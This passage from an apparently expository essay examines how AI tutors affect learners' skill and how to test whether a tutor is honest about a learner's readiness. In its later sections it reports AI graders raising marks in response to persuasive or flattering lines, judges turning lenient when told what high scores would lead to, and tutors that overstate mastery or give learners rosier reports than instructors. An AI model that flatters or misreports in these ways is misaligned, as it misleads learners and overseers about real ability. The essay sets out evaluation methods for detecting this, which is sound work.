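*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this evidence can be. In the study, 124 American adults, with an average age of 40, solved puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. Everyone worked alone in the first round. In the second, which lasted 20 minutes, some people could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. Everyone then worked alone again in a final round. The researchers used people's scores in the middle round to predict their scores in the last. The predictions were too high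 by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had used the AI, and too low by 0.15 for those who hadn't.

AI users' error was only about 6 percent of their final score, so the illusion was real but small. People also chose whether to ask for help, and those who asked may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. The randomized comparison points the same way, but less clearly. People who could get help cheaply improved less than people with no AI (1.32 versus 1.95 objects per minute), but the difference passes only a lenient statistical test.

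Wu and colleagues compared people's assisted scores with their later scores, not with what they believed about their own skill. The result shows that someone who judged her skill by her assisted score would be somewhat overconfident, but not that people do judge themselves this way. In the cover-letter trial, Lira and colleagues found no illusion of mastery among people who had practiced with AI.

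The two studies' findings are compatible. People wrote better after using the cover-letter tool, so confidence would have been justified, while the puzzle AI gave people a piece of the answer and explained nothing. How often the puzzle solvers asked for help was unrelated to how much they improved, once the researchers accounted for starting ability and other factors. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, although the researchers did not randomly assign how long people worked alone.

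When a tutor marks a skill as mastered, the learner could check this by waiting a while and then taking a short test without the tutor. If she has to reopen the tutor to get started, the mark may overstate what she can do on her own.

### Ready too early or too late

A tutor could reduce the risk of overstating mastery by requiring more practice, but this can waste learners' time. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, cite research in which needless practice made up as much as 58 percent of all practice in badly tuned systems. They studied how well the mastery threshold predicted success in the next lesson, using records from Rori, a chatbot that teaches math to children in several African countries. Children who finished a lesson with a mastery estimate of at least 0.98 got 83 percent of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69 percent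 for those between 0.95 and 0.98.

The 14-point gap overstates the case for a higher threshold. It shrank to about 4 points after Zhang and colleagues accounted for differences between children and between lessons. Most of the original gap arose because the children with the highest estimates tended to be stronger students already. Nobody randomized the threshold, so even the remaining 4 points may not all come from extra practice.

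For the clerk, the right threshold depends on what happens if she fails. The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose she is doing temporary office work and would earn $300 a week more as a technician, so each week of delay costs her $300. Failing an exam would cost her $1,450, which includes a $250 fee and four weeks of further study and waiting. Failing an interview would cost her $3,000, because suitable openings in her town are rare and the next is ten weeks away. She has a 50 percent chance of success now, and two more weeks of study would raise it to 80 percent.

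| | Expected cost of going now | Expected cost of waiting two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | 0.5 × $1,450 = $725 | $600 + 0.2 × $1,450 = $890 |
| Interview | 0.5 × $3,000 = $1,500 | $600 + 0.2 × $3,000 = $1,200 |

With these numbers, she should take the exam now, even though she has only a 50 percent chance of passing, but she should put off the interview. If the tutor told her that her chance was 50 percent, she could make both choices correctly. If it told her 90 percent, she would go to the interview too, expecting a cost of only $300.

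The calculation leaves out some reasons for caution. The clerk may not have a spare $250, and a 50-year-old who fails her first exam in decades may conclude that she is too old for this and give up. When the tutor marks a topic as mastered too soon in the middle of the course, the harm is harder to notice. The clerk moves on to routers without understanding addresses, and finds everything afterwards harder than it should be.

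A tutor that declares a learner ready too late can cost her as much as one that declares her ready too early. If she studies in the evenings for 45 weeks and spends a fifth of that time on skills she already has, she loses nine weeks, or $2,700, which is nearly twice the cost of a failed exam. She would learn of a failed exam from her score report, but she would never find out about the lost weeks, because needless practice feels like diligent study.

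### Who gets paid for a tick

Both errors hurt the clerk, but the company that sells the tutor may profit from one of them. Suppose a training agency pays the company $200 for each person who completes the course, and the company is choosing between a strict and a loose threshold. The table gives invented results for 100 learners.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the course | 60 | 80 |
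| Pass the exam | 48 | 44 |
| Complete the course but fail | 12 | 36 |
| Income at $200 per completion | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Income at $200 per pass | $9,600 | $8,800 |

Under the loose threshold, more people finish the course because fewer get stuck and quit, but fewer pass the exam because some who would have passed with more practice take it too soon. The company earns a third more, and three times as many people finish the course but fail the exam.

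This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. A product team could try both thresholds, see that completion went up under the loose one, and keep it, sincerely believing that it had made the course more engaging. A tutor can also overstate mastery without any change to the threshold. In the earlier example, a tutor that leaves hints out of its calculation lets the clerk through after three correct answers when she should need seven, and a company paid by completion has little reason to look for that mistake. If the company also trains the tutor to maximize completed modules, the tutor may learn to give the kind of hint that the calculation ignores.

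Other ways of paying can also create bad incentives. A monthly subscription rewards the company for keeping the clerk a little longer than she needs. Payment for each exam pass removes the reason to send people to the exam too early, but it gives the company a reason to hold them back until they are nearly certain to pass. It also gives the company a reason to turn away people who look unlikely to pass. An agency could also use a scoring rule, which would tie part of the fee to how well the tutor's stated probabilities match later results. That would at least penalize both overstating and understating a learner's readiness, provided that someone other than the company ran the exam.

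## How help can leave the learner dependent

A tutor that corrects the payroll clerk honestly and estimates her mastery accurately can still do so much of the work for her that she does well only when it is open. Discussions of dependence often confuse three situations that call for different responses.

If the tutor works out every practice fault for the clerk, she may finish the course without having diagnosed one herself and never form the skill. In that case, the tutoring should change. Or she may learn to diagnose faults, then gradually forget how during two years in a job where an AI assistant does it for her. This is skill atrophy, and if it is happening she should sometimes work without the AI. She may also have the AI look up port numbers because that is quicker than memorizing them. This is sensible and doesn't need correcting, as long as the tool is there when she needs it.

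A gap between a learner's assisted and unassisted scores can appear in all three situations, so the gap alone doesn't show which one she is in. To show that a skill never formed, researchers have to compare AI users with similar people who practiced without AI. To show that a skill atrophied, they also need to know what the AI users could do before they started using it.

What the learner does with the help also matters. Fan distinguishes the help a system offers from the thinking a learner does, and divides that thinking into planning, producing an answer, monitoring progress, checking and correcting. For example, the clerk could let the tutor name the faulty server and still check the diagnosis on a real PC.

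### Math practice with GPT-4

The best-known experiment took place at a high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues described it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, published in its final form in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practice with only their books and notes, with plain GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 set up to give hints.

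Students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems and 32 on the exam. Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 14 points, or 48 percent, but lowered exam scores by 5 points, or 17 percent. The hint version raised practice scores by 36 points, or 127 percent, and left exam scores almost unchanged, with a plausible effect between about 3 points worse and 2 points better. So the hints seem to have prevented most of the loss, but students who had them learned about as much as students who had a textbook and no AI.

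When asked for the answer, GPT-4 got the practice problems right only 51 percent of the time. Where it tended to make reasoning errors, students did worse on the practice problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem, which suggests that they had not absorbed its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying answers without taking them in. If so, a more accurate model would not help them learn, because they could copy its correct answers just as easily.

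The instructions given to plain GPT-4 help explain what happened. It was told to tutor the student but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully," and the most common message from students was "What is the answer?" This is a simple example of a tutor doing what the learner asks at the expense of her skill. The hint version asked students to show their work before it helped, gave as little information as possible at first, and was instructed never to provide the full solution. Teachers had also written correct solutions and notes on common mistakes for it, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from the hints alone.

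Students didn't notice the effects. Those who used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those who used the hint version thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who already have related skills can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

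According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent. This result is usually described as "17 percent lower", meaning 17 percentage points. That is a bigger loss than in the Turkish trial, where 17 percent was only about 5 percentage points. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, and an effect size of 0.74 SD. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD.

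The AI saved little time in return, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Its lead on the quiz was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the part most like a technician's work.

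Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people at work and found six ways of using the assistant. The four people who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65 percent, about the same score as people without AI. Two others had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and averaged 86 percent. They apparently still did a lot of thinking even though they received complete answers, which is consistent with Fan's distinction. But people chose how to use the assistant, and the groups are tiny, so the pattern is only suggestive.

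In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke objects that participants had little reason to learn the library, and asks whether separate study time could replace the learning that programmers now get from writing code. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, although they knew a quiz would follow. The clerk has a much better reason to learn, but a deadline may make her incentives more like theirs. An employer who wants AI to speed up the work would have to set aside some of the time saved for study.

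### Giving up sooner

Help might also make people less willing to struggle once it is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,222 American adults. People practiced either alone or with GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem. Those using GPT-5 then lost it without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems without AI.

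In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, while the control group solved 74 percent, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. However, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions.

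The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, or 0.20 SD. People with AI also skipped slightly more of the final problems (10 versus 7 percent), but this could be due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension and found a larger loss of 0.42 SD, with clearly more skipping (8 versus 1 percent). Fan gives about 0.42 SD as the result of the whole project, but that figure comes from the 168 people in the reading analysis, and the 0.20 SD from 585 people is at least as good a guide.

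In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints. Asking for hints may not be the reason for the difference. People in the AI group who reported not using the AI solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group, which had no AI. Using AI can't explain that gap, so it must come mostly from differences between the people, even though all the groups had scored similarly on the easy first test. The answer-seekers scored 12 points below the control group, and that gap could have the same kind of cause.

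These adults could already do simple fractions, and ten minutes with a chatbot can't have destroyed that skill, so the randomized difference needs another explanation. They may have missed a useful warm-up. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel tedious. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers and lost nothing by skipping, so the clerk would probably persist longer than they did. The researchers tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

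### Weeks later

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025), a study in Brazil, had the longest delay before testing. It gave 120 business students two weeks to prepare a short talk on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT however they liked, and the other half were told to avoid AI. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5 percent of the questions right and the other group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

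There are several reasons to treat this number with caution. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Barcaui assigned each student one topic for a talk, but the test covered all the topics. It is hard to see why the way students prepared one talk would affect their scores so much, unless they also studied the other topics. Nobody checked whether the control group avoided AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If that happened here, the true effect could be larger.

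Students with ChatGPT also studied for much less time, 3.2 hours on average compared with 5.8. Adjusting for study time reduces the gap from 11 points to 6.5. Guessing alone would give 20 percent on this test, so the ChatGPT group scored

(57.5 − 20) ÷ 3.2 = 11.7

points above guessing for each hour of study, and the other group

(68.5 − 20) ÷ 5.8 = 8.4.

This comparison is crude because students already knew some of the material and the first hours of study usually teach the most. But ChatGPT may have helped them learn faster, and they may then have stopped too early.

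Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting, but gave no test at the start, so the ChatGPT group may just have learned less. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested recall twice. They had 55 first-year students write short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users wrote better code, scoring 89 percent compared with 69. On questions about the tasks, they scored 41 percent immediately and 39 percent two days later, while the web search group scored 53 and then 52. Both groups forgot very little, so the difference was there from the start. Some of the questions concerned details of the students' own solutions, which people remember better if they wrote them.

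### When access to AI helped

The table shows what chance decided in each trial, and what learners decided for themselves.

| Trial | Decided by chance | Decided by learners | When tested | Effect of AI on unassisted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain GPT-4 | Which classes had it | Whether to ask for answers | Same session | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Which classes had it | How much to attempt first | Same session | No detectable effect |
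| Shen and Tamkin | Who had an assistant | How much code to delegate | Straight after | −0.74 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Who had GPT-5 | Answers, hints or no use | Straight after | −0.20 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Who had GPT-5 | How to use it | Straight after | −0.42 SD |
| Barcaui | ChatGPT or no AI | How to use it and how long to study | 45 days later | −0.68 SD |
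| Bergh and Vassar | ChatGPT or web search | How to use it | Straight after and 48 hours later | −12 points, then −13 |

The Middlebury students, by contrast, learned more with ordinary ChatGPT, and the cover-letter writers learned more after seeing what an AI tool did to their letters. Much of the difference is probably due to what the AI replaced. In Turkey, it replaced practice on problems similar to the exam's. The Middlebury students had to understand a new subject, and AI let them spend less time writing and more time reading about it.

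Study time probably explains some of the rest. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, both groups studied for the same amount of time, while Barcaui's students could stop whenever they felt ready. A learner who studies alone in the evenings can also stop whenever she feels ready. If the tutor makes the clerk feel that she understands routers after half an hour, she may stop there, although another half hour would have helped her.

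### From the classroom to the job

None of these experiments has lasted for years, so evidence about long-term effects comes mainly from records of what people did. Fan describes records of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, which suggests that they were learning less and copying more. However, other changes over the same years may have contributed to these results.

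Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Because the data don't show who used AI, Yao looked for traces it might leave, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, most users whose practice showed more of this pattern improved less. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

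There was no clear link among users who had reached one of two elite contests that ban AI. Among those who took up Codeforces in the AI era and reached the university contest, the users whose practice had shifted most toward the pattern were on higher-scoring teams, though this result is borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practice more rather than less. That is plausible, but good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, the shift did not closely match the release of the main AI tools, and Codeforces ratings come from unsupervised contests. The study is weak evidence that AI slowed anyone down.

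Atrophy is harder to study because researchers need people who were skilled before AI arrived. Yao cites a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After clinics introduced AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, doctors found at least one in 22.4 percent of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4 percent before. This would be a serious loss if the doctors had become worse at looking, but the study compared results before and after without random assignment. Patients or workloads may have changed, and if doctors tended to use the AI on patients more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

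Customer-service workers seem to have become better at working without AI after using it. An AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers raised the number of problems workers solved by 15 percent on average (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025). Yao reports that during outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they got it. Some of this improvement may have come from ordinary experience, but the workers may also have learned from reading hundreds of good replies, much as people learned from the revised cover letters. Their job is more like the clerk's future job than a doctor's is, at least when the clerk is talking to users.

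A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, also described by Yao, is perhaps the most useful evidence because it was randomized and involved working professionals. AI improved the drafts of everyone who had it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group, while junior lawyers did no better on average. Juniors who had used AI were more likely than juniors in the control group to score well, but also more likely to score poorly. Autor and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment, think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. A retraining course that reported only its average score could easily miss learners for whom AI had replaced learning.

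Workplace technology may also leave new workers with fewer chances to learn on the job. Yao mentions research on robotic surgery, where trainees had less to do because the expert controlled the robot from a console. Junior technicians have traditionally learned on easy faults. If a chatbot solves those before anyone sees them, a clerk retraining as a technician may get too little practice at work, even if she never asks an AI for help.

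### How much help, and when to stop

The obvious remedy is for the tutor to make the learner try before it helps. An attempt shows the tutor what she doesn't know, makes her recall what she does, and gives her a particular difficulty to keep in mind when she reads the explanation. The puzzle study by Wu and colleagues weakly supports this. A hint extends the attempt by getting her past one obstacle and leaving her the rest of the problem, but a badly trained tutor may give away the answer in its hint.

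Trying first isn't always the fastest way to learn, however. A beginner can spend a long time failing and learn little from it. Suppose a worked example takes the clerk 5 minutes to read and teaches her 0.3 units of skill, which is 0.06 units a minute. Solving a fault alone takes 8 minutes and teaches her 1 unit. If she fails after 8 minutes, she reads the example and gets 0.3 units from that. With a chance p of succeeding alone, her learning per minute from trying first is

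[p + 0.3(1 − p)] ÷ [8 + 5(1 − p)].

If p is 0.2, this is 0.037, and she would learn faster by reading examples. If p is 0.8, it is 0.096, and she should try first. The two methods are equally good when p is 0.48. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for A+ material, but they show why a tutor should give a lot of help at first and withdraw it as the learner improves.

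The tutor might first diagnose two faults like the 169.254 one from start to finish. It could then leave the last step of the next one to the clerk, later give hints only after she has made an attempt, and finally set mixed faults with no help. If she fails several in a row, it should bring back some of the help. By contrast, the hint version of GPT-4 used in Turkey gave more help the longer a student struggled with a problem, but was not designed to give less over the semester. None of the trials in the table tested gradual withdrawal, so the case for it rests on reasoning like this and on older research on desirable difficulties.

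The AI can also give the learner practice. Yao cites research on chess players, whose ratings rose by roughly 11 points a year when they trained with computers, with the gains going mostly to lower-rated players. A chess computer takes the opponent's place, but the player still chooses their own moves. Similarly, an A+ tutor could play a confused user or simulate a broken network, and wait to comment until the clerk has finished.

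### When withholding help backfires

A tutor that refuses to explain can waste the learner's time. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received math help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17 percent. Those who received no help had plenty of opportunity to struggle, but their gains were only 1.85 percent.

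Prompting people to reflect can fail for a similar reason. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which randomly varied the AI feedback that 329 students received. Students given direct advice on what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who were only prompted to reflect. Students who revise more don't necessarily learn more, but a beginner who doesn't know what is wrong with her work can't do much with a request to reconsider it.

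Withholding help also works much better when learners can't get it elsewhere. In Turkey, a teacher and a member of staff made sure that students didn't open other websites. The clerk can open another chatbot in a second tab, and she may well do so if the tutor keeps asking her what she thinks. Liu and colleagues expect tutors that ask questions to be only a partial remedy, because answers are so easy to get elsewhere.

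For an adult studying alone, the best compromise is probably to give her the full explanation when she insists, then set a similar fault later without help. If she solves it, the explanation worked. If she doesn't, the tutor has found a gap, and she has a reason to take the next attempt more seriously. This takes her a few minutes, and the tutor doesn't have to guess whether she was being lazy or really stuck.

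### Whether unassisted skill is the right goal

The clerk will have AI at work, so a course that requires her to do everything without it could spend weeks on tasks she will never need to do alone. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They tested whether people could understand code and find faults in it, but left out code writing because a programmer can easily look up the exact wording of a command.

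The case for being able to work unaided is strongest where someone has to notice that the AI is wrong. Yao cites an experiment in which management consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percent less likely to get the right answer to a problem that was beyond the model's ability. In another experiment Yao cites, both novice doctors and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with wrong advice from an AI than with no advice. Current models make far fewer mistakes than those models did, so the argument is weaker for routine work. But as mistakes become rarer, people get less practice at catching them. A similar worry about autopilots led the US Federal Aviation Administration to advise pilots to use them less.

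How much this matters for the clerk depends on which faults reach her. Suppose she handles 40 a week. Of those the AI can't solve, she would solve 60 percent if she has good diagnostic skills and 10 percent if she doesn't. If the AI can solve 38 of the 40, having those skills means she solves one more fault a week. If a chatbot has already dealt with the easy ones, and the AI can't solve 20 of the 40, she solves ten more. An employer might pay for several more weeks of training in the second case but not in the first.

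The employer could therefore test her both with and without AI. Without AI, she should be able to find out why a PC has no IP address, choose a safe repair and explain what she did, though she can look up port numbers. With AI, she should be able to work at a reasonable speed and catch a few mistakes the examiner has planted in its advice.

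## Testing whether a tutor is honest about learners

For testing purposes, a tutor is honest about a learner if its assessment of her skill matches what she can later do and doesn't depend on who stands to gain. Evaluators can apply this definition without deciding whether a program can intend to deceive. They can check accuracy by comparing the tutor's predictions with learners' results, and check for bias by giving it the same work while changing who stands to gain from the assessment.

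### Predict, wait, then test

Suppose 100 people, including the payroll clerk, are finishing an A+ course with the same AI tutor. An evaluator picks a task that none of them has seen, such as diagnosing and fixing a laptop that won't join an office network within 30 minutes. The tutor gets a description of the kind of task but not the fault, so it can't coach people on the answer. For each learner, it states the probability that she will pass without AI in two weeks. The evaluator stores these numbers where the company can't change them. Two weeks later, everyone attempts the task without AI, and an instructor from another organization, who hasn't seen the predictions, marks the results against criteria written in advance.

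The two-week delay means the tutor's predictions must allow for forgetting. An outside instructor should mark the test, because a company that marked its own learners could pass anyone its tutor had called ready. Learners whom the tutor expects to fail must also take the test, to show whether it underrates people. Some learners will drop out during the two weeks, and they are probably weaker than those who stay. The evaluator should report how many dropped out and recalculate the results with them counted as failures.

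The tutor has to give the learner's chance of passing the task as a number, because "nearly ready" is too vague to be proved wrong. A tutor that uses knowledge tracing must first convert its mastery estimates into a chance of passing that particular task.

### Scoring the predictions

A tutor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often learners pass. Of the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 percent should pass. The Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts, measures how far off the predictions are. It counts a pass as 1 and a fail as 0:

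Brier score = average of (probability − result)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose 70 of the 100 learners pass. A tutor that said 0.95 for everyone scores

0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27,

which is worse than always saying 0.5. A tutor that said 0.70 for everyone scores

0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21.

Shading a prediction up or down doesn't help. If a learner's chance really is 0.7, saying 0.7 gives the best expected score.

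But a tutor that gives everyone 0.70 is useless for deciding who needs more practice. The clerk's real chance might be 95 percent and another learner's 20 percent, yet both would get the same number. An instructor with time to help 30 people could do no better with these estimates than by choosing at random. The tutor could have earned its score of 0.21 from last year's pass rate, without looking at anyone's work.

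The evaluator therefore also needs to measure how well the tutor tells strong learners from weak ones. One measure is how often the tutor gives a learner who passes a higher probability of passing than one who fails, counting ties as half. The most important figure for the clerk is probably the share of "ready" learners who fail. The table compares four tutors with the same 100 learners, assuming each tutor calls a learner ready at a probability of 0.80 or above.

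| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Ranks a pass above a fail | Called ready | "Ready" learners who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for everyone | 0.27 | 50% | 100 | 30% |
| 0.70 for everyone | 0.21 | 50% | 0 | No one called ready |
| 0.90 for 60 people (54 pass), 0.40 for 40 (16 pass) | 0.15 | 79% | 60 | 10% |
| 0.99 for the same 60, 0.80 for the same 40 | 0.22 | 79% | 100 | 30% |

The tutor in the last row separates strong learners from weak ones exactly as well as the tutor above it, but its numbers are too high, so it sends everyone to the exam.

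The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. Knowing only the pass rate gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The tutor that says 0.95 is 25 points too high, which adds 0.25², or about 0.06. The tutor in the third row is perfectly calibrated and gains from telling people apart. Its two groups pass at rates 20 points above and 30 points below the average, so it subtracts

0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06

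and ends up at 0.15.

A tutor could cut the failure rate among "ready" learners to zero by calling hardly anyone ready. The evaluator should therefore also report how many of the learners not called ready pass. In the third row, 16 of these 40 learners pass, and the tutor would have kept them practicing longer than they needed.

A hundred learners is not many for this purpose. If 60 people each have a 0.9 chance of passing, luck alone could produce a pass rate from about 82 to 98 percent. Narrowing that range to three points either way takes about 400 people with the same chance of passing, which is easy for a large company but hard for a single training program.

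Borchers and colleagues ran a limited version of this test when they compared GPT-4.1's predictions with chemistry students' next steps. The predictions were far too high but fairly consistent, with a correlation of about 0.77 between repeated runs, so checking for consistency would not have revealed the problem. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) cites more encouraging research, in which the confidence stated by models like GPT-4 was often better calibrated than their internal probabilities. But that research concerns models' confidence in their own answers, which is different from predicting what a beginner will manage in two weeks.

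### The same work with a plea attached

Poor calibration doesn't show why a tutor is wrong. To find out whether it is telling people what they want to hear, an evaluator can use matched pairs, submitting the same work twice with one accompanying sentence changed. If the tutor's verdict changes systematically, the sentence must be responsible.

For example, the evaluator could take a diagnosis written by the clerk that deserves to fail and submit one copy unchanged. In each of three other copies, the clerk adds one claim, either that she will lose her home if she doesn't get this job, that her instructor has already approved the work, or that she needs the result by five o'clock. To test the effect of money, the evaluator adds a sentence to the company's standing instructions saying that the company earns $200 for every learner who passes. EduFrameTrap similarly keeps the misconception constant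 and varies how the student objects.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether seven kinds of persuasive line could raise the marks that 14 language models gave to math solutions on a scale of 0 to 5. GPT-4o wrote the solutions with deliberate errors, and people checked them. The researchers analyzed four of the models in detail on six sets of problems, which gives 24 combinations. A line suggesting that the marker had approved similar reasoning before raised the average mark in 22 of them. A claim that a math expert had validated the answer raised it in 18, flattery in 16 and an appeal to hardship in only seven.

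Even the most effective line raised marks by an average of only 3.6 percent, and this average leaves out the combinations in which marks didn't rise. The appeal to hardship did badly. With this kind of appeal, one large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave lower marks on all six sets. The wording may be the reason, because the published example begins with an admission that the solution "may have certain limitations", which is practically an instruction to look for a mistake. A plea in a matched-pair test should therefore not mention the quality of the work.

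The models also marked faulty solutions generously without any persuasion. On one set of problems, Qwen 2.5 72B gave them an average of 3.48 out of 5 with no persuasive line and 3.59 with the most effective one. Some of those marks may be fair credit for reasoning that was sound apart from a slip. But a matched-pair test measures only the difference between the two scores, so a tutor that flatters everyone equally will pass.

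*Context Over Content* (2026) applies the method to the consequences of scoring, which is close to the $200 fee case. It adds one sentence to an AI judge's instructions saying what will follow from high or low scores, and leaves the material being judged unchanged. Judges became more lenient when told that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, though the researchers had expected them to become stricter.

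Changing only one thing between two versions of a test is surprisingly hard. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests whether seeing an earlier score changes the mark an AI judge gives. The version with the score also contains an attempt number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. An evaluator could make a similar mistake with the clerk's work by adding a plea that makes the message longer or clumsier. The copy without the plea should therefore include an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as one saying she is writing at her kitchen table.

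Language models can also give different verdicts on identical text, so some verdicts will change by chance. Suppose a tutor marks 200 faulty diagnoses, with and without a plea. In 18 pairs the plea turns a fail into a pass, and in two it turns a pass into a fail. The net effect is

(18 − 2) ÷ 200 = 8 percentage points.

If the plea made no difference, the 20 changes should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 18 to 2 would occur less than once in 2,000 tests.

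The tutor may reasonably change its advice even when its verdict should stay the same. If the clerk has an exam tomorrow, the tutor can sensibly tell her what to revise tonight, but the exam doesn't make her diagnosis any more correct. Evaluators can compare the wording of feedback as well as the marks. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) does this with 600 middle-school essays, collecting feedback on them with and without a description of the student.

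A tutor that fails a matched-pair test may not have harmed the learner. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing with help from AI personas that varied in sycophancy. Quality rose by 0.24 points on a five-point scale with the most sycophantic persona and 0.34 with the objective one, and the final drafts did not differ significantly after adjusting for people's first drafts. But people revised these drafts with AI help, so the results don't show what they learned.

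### Planted errors and two reports

Planted errors can reveal a tutor that flatters everyone equally. The evaluator puts a known mistake into otherwise good work, such as wiping a disk before copying the customer's files, and counts how often the tutor identifies it. About half of the samples should have no mistake, because otherwise a tutor that always complained would look excellent.

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *MisconceptDialogue* that a test can mislead if it includes no correct work. They asked five small open models whether a student had made a mistake. On two collections in which every student was wrong, the models did better when they saw the whole conversation instead of only the last reply. On a third collection, which included correct answers, all five did worse with the whole conversation. They said more often that a student was wrong, so they caught 79 percent of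 the mistakes instead of 57 percent, but recognized only 20 percent of the correct answers instead of 44 percent.

An evaluator can also plant an error in the tutor's notes about a learner. Lee and colleagues told tutors the student's actual misconception in some dialogues and a different one in others. The success rate barely changed, which suggests that the tutors made little use of the notes. The researchers used simulated students because deliberately misinforming a tutor about a real student could do harm. The main models they tested were much smaller than today's leading ones.

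Even a tutor that finds every mistake may tell the learner less than it tells her instructor. To check, the evaluator asks the tutor to write a report for each of them from the same record. Separate groups of readers then see one report each and estimate the learner's chance of passing the exam. Suppose the average estimate is 45 percent among readers of the instructor's report and 75 percent among readers of the learner's. The learner's report can have a kinder tone, but a 30-point gap could lead her to book an exam that her instructor would advise against.

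*JANUS* (2026), which tests how language models present facts for an institution with a goal, offers a more detailed method. It matches each sentence to the fact behind it, and an AI judge scores whether the wording favors the goal. Softening bad news or adding reassurance counts as favoring it. A fact that the tutor leaves out has no wording to score, so the evaluator also needs a list of facts that the tutor should include in its reports to both the learner and the instructor. No published test seems to compare the two reports in this way.

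### What most studies measure instead

Few studies of LLM tutors come close to testing learners later without help. Adak and colleagues rank the 88 studies in their October 2026 review by the strongest claim about learners that each can support.

| Evidence | Studies that stop here | Studies that get at least this far |
|---|---|---|
| A component or a single reply works | 12 | 88 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 | 76 |
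| Later behavior or success on the task | 17 | 27 |
| Measured learning by real people | 9 | 10 |
| Learning that lasts or transfers to new problems | 1 | 1 |

Of the 34 studies that reported some later outcome, only ten measured human learning, and only one reached the top of the ladder. These counts are not failure rates, because researchers studying how to simulate a student have no reason to measure learning. The ladder also doesn't rank how well researchers ran their studies.

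Testing the tutor's predictions doesn't fit neatly on this ladder. Like the top level, it requires real people and a delayed test, but it doesn't show that the tutor taught them anything. A tutor could teach badly and still predict accurately that most of its learners will fail.

### Three well-known benchmarks

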